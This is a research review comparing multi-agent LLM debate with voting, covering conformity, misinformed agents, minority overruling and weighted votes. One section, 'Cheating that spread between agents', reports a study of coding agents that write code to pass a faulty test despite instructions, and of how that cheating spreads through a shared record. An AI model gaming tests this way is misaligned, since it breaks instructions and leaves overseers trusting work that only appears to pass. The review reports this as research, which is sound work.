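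Mixing models did not give debate an advantage. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate averaged 88.4%, while a vote among nine answers from the same models averaged 89.4%. The gap was almost the same on a second set of questions. Mixed teams overturned a wrong opening majority 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams made of copies of one model. But a vote among mixed models also benefits from their different errors, without the risk of losing a right answer during discussion. Debate clearly won in only one arrangement, by 2.8 points on MMLU, when five agents ran on four models and the weakest model was used twice.

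Debate may have less effect on models that reason at length. According to *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B changed between 2.2% and 6.1% of its answers, while other models of similar size changed between 42% and 90%. On one benchmark, debate raised the reasoning version's accuracy from 85% for a single agent to 90%, but used 14.6 times as many tokens. A vote without discussion might have produced the same gain with fewer tokens.

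In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) found similar stability in committees that included GPT-5.6 models and Qwen3.8-27B. On 50 opinion questions, the agents ended with the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, although their prompts sometimes told them to challenge each other. Opinion questions have no right answer, so the study can't show whether the few changes were improvements. If agents change their answers as rarely on factual questions, a vote after the debate will rarely differ from the one before it.

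### Reasoning tasks

For arithmetic and school-level word problems, a plain vote is a better choice than debate. In tests that gave both methods the same number of model calls, voting beat debate for Huang and colleagues and matched it for Ferreira and colleagues, who used much newer models. Wrong answers to these problems tend to differ from one another, which makes them less likely to outvote the correct answer.

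The results are closer on harder questions. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. They compared methods by estimated computing time, including the time to move the model's weights through memory and the time agents in a debate spend reading each other's answers. The best debate, with four agents and two rounds, scored 70.0%. The best vote, with ten answers, scored 68.7%, and a single answer scored 64.3%.

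This win meets the resource condition better than most, but debate led by only 13 questions out of 1,000, which is less than the standard error of the difference, assuming the two scores are independent. Both scores are also the best of several configurations on the same questions, and debate had more settings to vary. With a different model, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that debate scored 1.5 points below a vote using the same number of tokens on the same benchmark. Together, these results suggest that any difference on MMLU-Pro is small.

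An average effect near zero can hide large effects on individual questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beat voting only slightly on average, because many wins and losses cancelled out. A system that could predict the wins would benefit from debating only those questions, but the paper's method could only find questions where debate was safe, not those where it was useful.

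### Factual tasks

On factual questions with short answers, debate sometimes scores higher than voting when it uses more model calls. Choi and colleagues found this with Qwen on medicine questions and CommonsenseQA. When both methods used the same number of calls, Ferreira and colleagues found a tie on MMLU and a 2.3-point lead for voting on CommonsenseQA.

In *Large language model-based multiagent collaboration for abstract screening toward automated systematic reviews*, Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade (2026) compared the methods on a practical task. A systematic review collects all the studies on a medical question, and researchers must first sort through thousands of abstracts to find the relevant ones. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash screened 66,622 records from 28 reviews, judging whether each record met its review's criteria.

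In the method without debate, the program turns each model's written judgement into a score, averages the three scores and ranks the records by that average. The paper calls this "majority voting", although the program doesn't count votes. In the debate, each model read the other two judgements once and revised its own. The table shows the share of the reading that a researcher could skip and still find 95% of the relevant studies.

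| Method | Eight reviews of diagnostic tests | Twenty reviews of treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku alone | 40.7% | 43.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku after debate | 54.0% | 59.9% |
| Average of three models, no debate | 68.0% | 60.6% |
| Average of three models after debate | 57.9% | 58.9% |

Debate helped Haiku, the weakest model, far more than the others, and GPT-4o mini got slightly worse on the treatment reviews. The group as a whole gained nothing. After the debate, the three models' scores were more closely correlated, so averaging them removed fewer errors. Debating also raised the cost of the averaged method from $111 to $526. However, the program scored the full reasoning before the debate but only the short final answer after it, and this cruder scoring may account for some of the debate's loss.

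Whole biographies cannot be put to a simple vote, so Ferreira and colleagues pooled nine independent ones and had three models judge the claims. Of the claims the judges could verify, 64.6% were correct in the pooled biographies, compared with 55.6% after debate and 54.6% for a single agent. Pooling differs from voting, and part of its lead may reflect how the researchers combined the texts. Debate gained only one percentage point over a single agent, which is a more direct comparison.

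The case for discussion is stronger when the agents hold different facts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every agent receives the same prompt, their messages can't add evidence that the prompt lacks. The messages can only help the agents use the prompt better, which more independent attempts may do as well. The proof covers only what the agents are given, not facts that one model learned in training and another didn't.

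When each agent has a different document, the agents can combine their information by talking but not by voting. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this on Hidden Profile, a task that splits the evidence among the agents. Debate beat a set of independent answers, though that set had a smaller budget. But debate scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and below a placebo debate whose messages had the wrong content. Splitting the evidence was not enough to make debate work, because the agents also had to pass on the relevant facts and put them together.

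## Recognising agreement on a wrong answer

Debate can leave a group more united without making it more accurate. The agents may give in to the larger side, one faulty agent may persuade the rest, or the final vote may overrule a minority that is right. The final answer doesn't show which of these happened, but the record of the debate can if the program saves every agent's answer in every round.

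### Counting corrections and subversions

An audit uses questions whose answers the designer already knows. For each question, the program applies the voting rule to the agents' first answers and again to their final answers, then marks each winning answer right or wrong. Corrections and subversions here are changes in the winning answer, not in an individual agent's answer.

Suppose a group is right on 70 of 100 questions before debate. Debate corrects 8 of the 30 wrong answers and changes 9 of the 70 right ones to wrong ones.

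| | Right after debate | Wrong after debate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before debate | 61 | 9 | 70 |
| Wrong before debate | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

Accuracy fell by only one point, but 17 answers changed. Debate corrected 27% of the wrong answers and subverted 13% of the right ones. Accuracy still fell because more answers were right than wrong before the debate. Suppose also that the number of unanimous groups rose from 40 to 90. Only 69 of the final answers are right, so at least 21 of the 90 unanimous answers are wrong.

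Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, audited real debates in this way. Three copies of GLM-4.6 were right on 152 of 200 MMLU-Pro questions before debate and 151 afterwards, with five corrections and six subversions. The number of changed answers is a poor guide to whether the changes are corrections or subversions. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers at almost the same rate, but debate subverted 2.2% of Sonnet's correct majorities and 8.5% of Llama's.

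Across 6,925 debates, 59% of the subversions began in the first debate round. Li and colleagues replayed 6,525 of the debates under a policy of keeping the opening majority. This prevented 251 subversions but lost 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 points, though the policy would have looked beneficial if only subversions had been counted.

Small differences can also come from the scoring. On GPQA, Mistral Small 4 had 21 corrections and 20 subversions, a net gain of one. Leaving out four questions without a valid opening majority turned this into a net loss of one.

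### Why agreement doesn't measure accuracy

Agreement measures how many agents give the same answer, not whether that answer is correct. If ten agents split 6-4 and the four join the six, agreement rises to 100% whether the six were right or wrong. After a debate, agents may agree only because they copied one another, which cannot happen when they answer independently.

*The Cost of Consensus* compared debate with private revision, in which each agent reconsiders its own answer without seeing the others'. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered 100 hard MMLU questions in each of three runs.

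| | Average agreement | Accuracy of the vote | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 90.1% | 60.7% | 17,401 |
| Private revision | 81.7% | 66.7% | 6,170 |

Debate produced more agreement and less accuracy, but the two can also fall together. On arithmetic problems with large numbers, replacing private revision with debate among copies of Ministral-3-8B lowered agreement from 55.2% to 42.3% and accuracy from 48.3% to 20.7%. A limit of 350 tokens per reply may have contributed to that loss.

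An agent's stated agreement may also hide a remaining conflict. *Silent Dissent* (Ni, 2026) examined the internal activity of models that had given in to a unanimous majority. That activity still contained traces of the intermediate fact behind their original answer, although in Llama 3.1 8B the traces were clear only when the prompt hid that answer.

### Giving in to the larger side

An agent that sees most of the others choose a different answer may treat their number as evidence that they are right. This helps when the majority is right, but when the others share a mistake, it removes the right answer from the debate.

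To measure this effect, researchers have to separate it from changes of answer that would have happened anyway. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions to five copies of GPT-4o. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

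Agents changed their answer in 37% of cases even when they reconsidered alone. In the 3,277 cases where an agent kept its answer after reconsidering alone, it switched to another agent's answer 960 times (29.3%) when it saw the other agents' answers without their reasoning. Of these switches, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

Majority-vote accuracy over all 4,900 questions was 77.35%, whether agents reconsidered privately or read one another's reasoning. Compared with private reconsideration, reading the reasoning made 107 majority answers right and 107 others wrong, and it used 57% more tokens.

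Hao and colleagues also constructed sets of four peer answers to test the effect of numbers directly. Each row covers 250 trials.

| Peers with the right answer | Agent's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

One right peer among four therefore helped only a little. This limits what debate can achieve, because *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents rarely reversed a wrong consensus, but that these reversals contributed most to final accuracy.

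In the record of a debate, conformity looks like an agent switching to the previous round's most common answer without identifying any error in its own work. Some agents give no reasons at all. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) found that, on one dataset, 5.0% of the responses that shared the agreed answer after ordinary debate contained no reasoning steps. A control run without peers shows how many of the switches would have happened anyway.

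### One faulty agent

An agent can mislead the others by accident, for example by retrieving a false document. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave one of three debating agents a false passage that pointed to a wrong answer. They compared the debate with a vote among three independent answers, one from an agent that had read the same passage. The tasks were pronoun puzzles, moral judgements and multi-step factual questions.

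With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On the moral judgements it was worse for all three models tested, by 7 to 12 percentage points. The two uninformed agents can outvote the misinformed one, but a debate gives it time to persuade them to change their answers.

Debates contained on average 0.17 to 0.53 switches toward the misinformed agent's answer, compared with 0.03 to 0.15 toward an uninformed agent's. The misinformed agent had more influence because it disagreed more often, not because it was more persuasive. When another agent disagreed with it, that agent adopted its answer no more often than it adopted an uninformed dissenter's. The misinformed agent's influence also depended on when it spoke.

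When two or all three agents had read the false passage, debate often beat the vote, by up to 24 points. Discussion can therefore correct some errors that a vote would keep. Becker and colleagues used only passages that two judging models had checked for how misleading they were, so ordinary retrieval errors may be less harmful.

A confident agent may have a similar effect. In *The Cost of Consensus*, agents leaned toward the peer that stated the highest confidence. But the prompt always listed that peer first, so its position may have caused some of the effect.

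The sign of a faulty agent is an answer that starts with one agent and spreads to the others, often along with a particular claim or source. Rerunning the debate without that agent's message or document shows whether it caused the others to change their answers.

### Cheating that spread between agents

Agents can influence one another without exchanging arguments. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could pass only by writing code aimed at the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated this way 7% of the time when they worked alone.

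Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed each teammate's code and whether it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a cheat pass, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In live teams, the agents that see a cheat may also be working on problems that invite cheating, so planting a cheat is a cleaner test of the effect of seeing one. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

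Official approval explains part of the effect. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Most agents still copied the cheat, and Vaid suggests this was partly because the record showed them a method that worked. Warnings from honest teammates helped, especially before the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second.

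The experiments show that a visible example, especially one with official approval, can change what other agents do, but not how readily an honest mistake spreads. The agents had been told not to cheat, but only the cheating code would pass. An agent in an ordinary debate gains nothing by adopting a wrong answer and may not know that it is wrong. The 29.3% that Hao and colleagues measured comes from a situation closer to ordinary debate, and those switches included slightly more corrections than subversions.

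### When the vote overrules a right minority

Sometimes an agent keeps the right answer throughout the debate but loses the vote. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and answered alone before debating for two rounds. They ended with a 2-1 split on 686 of 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, and the minority was right in 175 of these splits (25.5%). The share ranged from 14.0% on WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, to 47.0% on CommonsenseQA.

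The majority vote was right on 74.3% of all questions. A perfect rule for overturning 2-1 votes would have reached 84.3%, but always siding with the minority would have lowered accuracy by 19 points.

Minority Sentinel uses a small classifier to decide which votes to overturn.

1. It describes each split debate with 22 measurements. Ten concern the argument, such as whether the minority kept its position and introduced new points. Four describe the votes, and eight come from GPT-4o's assessment of the reasoning, made without the answer key.
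2. A set of decision trees, trained on debates with known answers, turns these measurements into a probability that the minority is right.
3. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the system returns the minority's answer. The thresholds ranged from 0.60 on GSM8K to 0.94 on WinoGrande.

The classifier overturned 48 votes, 39 of them correctly and nine wrongly. The net gain of 30 questions raised accuracy by 1.7 points. GPT-4o did worse when it read the debates and decided directly, because it overturned the vote more often. It chose a correct minority answer on 70 questions but rejected a correct majority answer on 94, so accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

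The gain may be smaller on new questions, because He and colleagues chose each benchmark's threshold using the same questions on which they measured the gain. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.1 points. The method also needs debates with known answers for training, and the paper doesn't compare it with a vote on the agents' first answers.

The most useful measurement was how often agents endorsed the reasoning on each side. A 2-1 result is worth rechecking if the record shows that the minority's reasoning received almost as much support as the majority's, or that the minority found an error the majority never answered.

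### Weighting votes without an answer key

A plain vote gives a weak model as much influence as a strong one. Ai, Pan and colleagues, in *Beyond Majority Voting* (revised in 2026), weight the votes by accuracy instead. If a model is right with probability x on questions with K options, and the models err independently, its best weight is

w = ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x)).

Suppose model A is right 90% of the time on two-option questions, and models B and C are each right 60% of the time. A's weight is ln 9, or 2.20, and B and C each have a weight of ln 1.5, or 0.41. If B and C both disagree with A, a plain vote picks their answer, but the weighted vote picks A's by 2.20 to 0.81. A is right in 80% of such cases.

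The designer can estimate these accuracies without an answer key by measuring how often each pair of models agrees. In the example, A agrees with B on 58% of questions and with C on 58%, while B and C agree on 52%. For two models with accuracies x and y, independence implies that

2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2x − 1)(2y − 1).

The three pairs therefore give 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. For A, (2x − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so x is 0.9, assuming A does better than guessing. With real data, the program finds the accuracies that best fit all the observed agreement rates.

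A second rule, inverse surprising popularity, uses the relations between models' answers directly. Suppose two of four models are always right and the other two guess between two options. When both guessers are wrong, the vote ties 2-2. The rule scores each answer by taking its actual votes and subtracting the votes expected if every other model had given the opposite answer. The right answer scores 2 − 1.67 = 0.33 and the wrong one 2 − 2.33 = −0.33. The rule is always right in this example, while a vote with random tie-breaks is right 87.5% of the time.

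With four models from different companies, the estimated weights raised MMLU accuracy from 89.3% to 90.4%. On questions where at least two of the models chose the same wrong option, accuracy rose from 17.2% to 24.8%. The calculation takes seconds, but it needs the same models' answers to many questions.

The main weakness is that the program may give too much weight to two models that make the same mistakes, because their frequent agreement can look like reliability. The weights still raised MMLU accuracy from 87.2% to about 88.6% in a test with eight models that included two from each family.

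The formula gives copies of one model equal weights, which amounts to a plain vote. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* instead treats each group of eight sampled answers as a voter. If a voter's answers are inconsistent, it passes much of its weight to voters with similar reasoning. This raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 40.7% to 42.2%.

### Comparing the remedies

To improve accuracy, a remedy has to prevent more subversions than corrections. Hao and colleagues tested an intervention that made agents less likely to adopt any peer's answer. It reduced both subversions and corrections, with no detectable gain in accuracy. The table compares the drawbacks of five remedies that are more targeted.

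| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | errors that copies share | access to several models of similar strength |
| Hidden first answers | pressure before an agent has formed its own view | none if all agents already answer alone first |
| Stated confidence | every answer carrying the same weight | a short addition to each message, and often training |
| An agent assigned to object | agreement without scrutiny | at least one extra call |
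| Tests or retrieved sources | errors that no agent notices | running code or searching, and checking the results |

Mixing different models may make debate less likely to turn right answers into wrong ones. On MMLU, ordinary debate changed 14.9% of all answers from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right. With the mixed models in *HCP-MAD*, the figures were 1.1% and 6.4%. That system also ends many debates early, so the mixture may not explain the whole difference. Adding weak models can lower the score. In *SLMJury* (2026), where small models judged answers, the best mixed panel scored 84.5%, compared with 87.8% for its strongest member alone.

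Having each agent answer before it sees the others' work takes little effort, and it improved results in the drafting experiment by Kaesberg and colleagues. The agent should still be able to see its own first answer. When Ni hid it, Qwen3.5-4B gave in to the majority on 89% of questions, up from 8%.

Having agents revise their answers without ever seeing each other's is also a serious alternative to debate. This private revision scored higher than debate in all six comparisons in *The Cost of Consensus*, though not always significantly. Li and colleagues found debate 1.4 to 4.8 points ahead when ties counted as wrong, but most of this lead disappeared when ties received partial credit.

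**Stated confidence.** *Debate Only When Necessary* (2025) starts a debate only when the model's confidence is low, and shows agents one another's confidence scores. With Llama 3.3 70B on StrategyQA, 87.4% of the changed answers went from wrong to right. But in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, a small Qwen model's estimates of its own accuracy were slightly worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

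Training can help. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, debate with diverse first answers and trained confidence scored 2.0 points higher with Qwen and 0.9 points higher with Llama than debate after similar training without the confidence reward.

**An agent assigned to object.** Forcing an agent to attack every answer can mislead the group, as the earlier test of opposing roles showed. A more careful approach is to have the agent look for evidence against each candidate answer. *AgentCDM* trained a model based on Qwen-7B to do this and choose the final answer. Given candidate answers from Llama 3 8B, the trained model scored 76.4% on MMLU, compared with 66.5% for plurality. But Llama scored only 68.4% when it followed the same procedure without the training, so most of the gain came from using a different, trained model.

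Asking agents for accuracy is not enough to prevent subversions. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), telling agents that they would earn a reward for each right answer did not significantly reduce subversions.

Tests and retrieved sources can catch a mistake that every agent shares, but only if they are themselves correct. In experiments by Becker and colleagues, a relevant true passage raised a single agent's accuracy, while a false one lowered it by 12 to 43 points. A one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points in debates that ended with a vote, and did not significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true.

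Vaid's faulty test, which rejected correct code and accepted cheats, shows the same danger in programming. A separate AI reviewer that read the code approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the shared record still cheated. Keeping rejected work out of the record may matter as much as detecting cheats.
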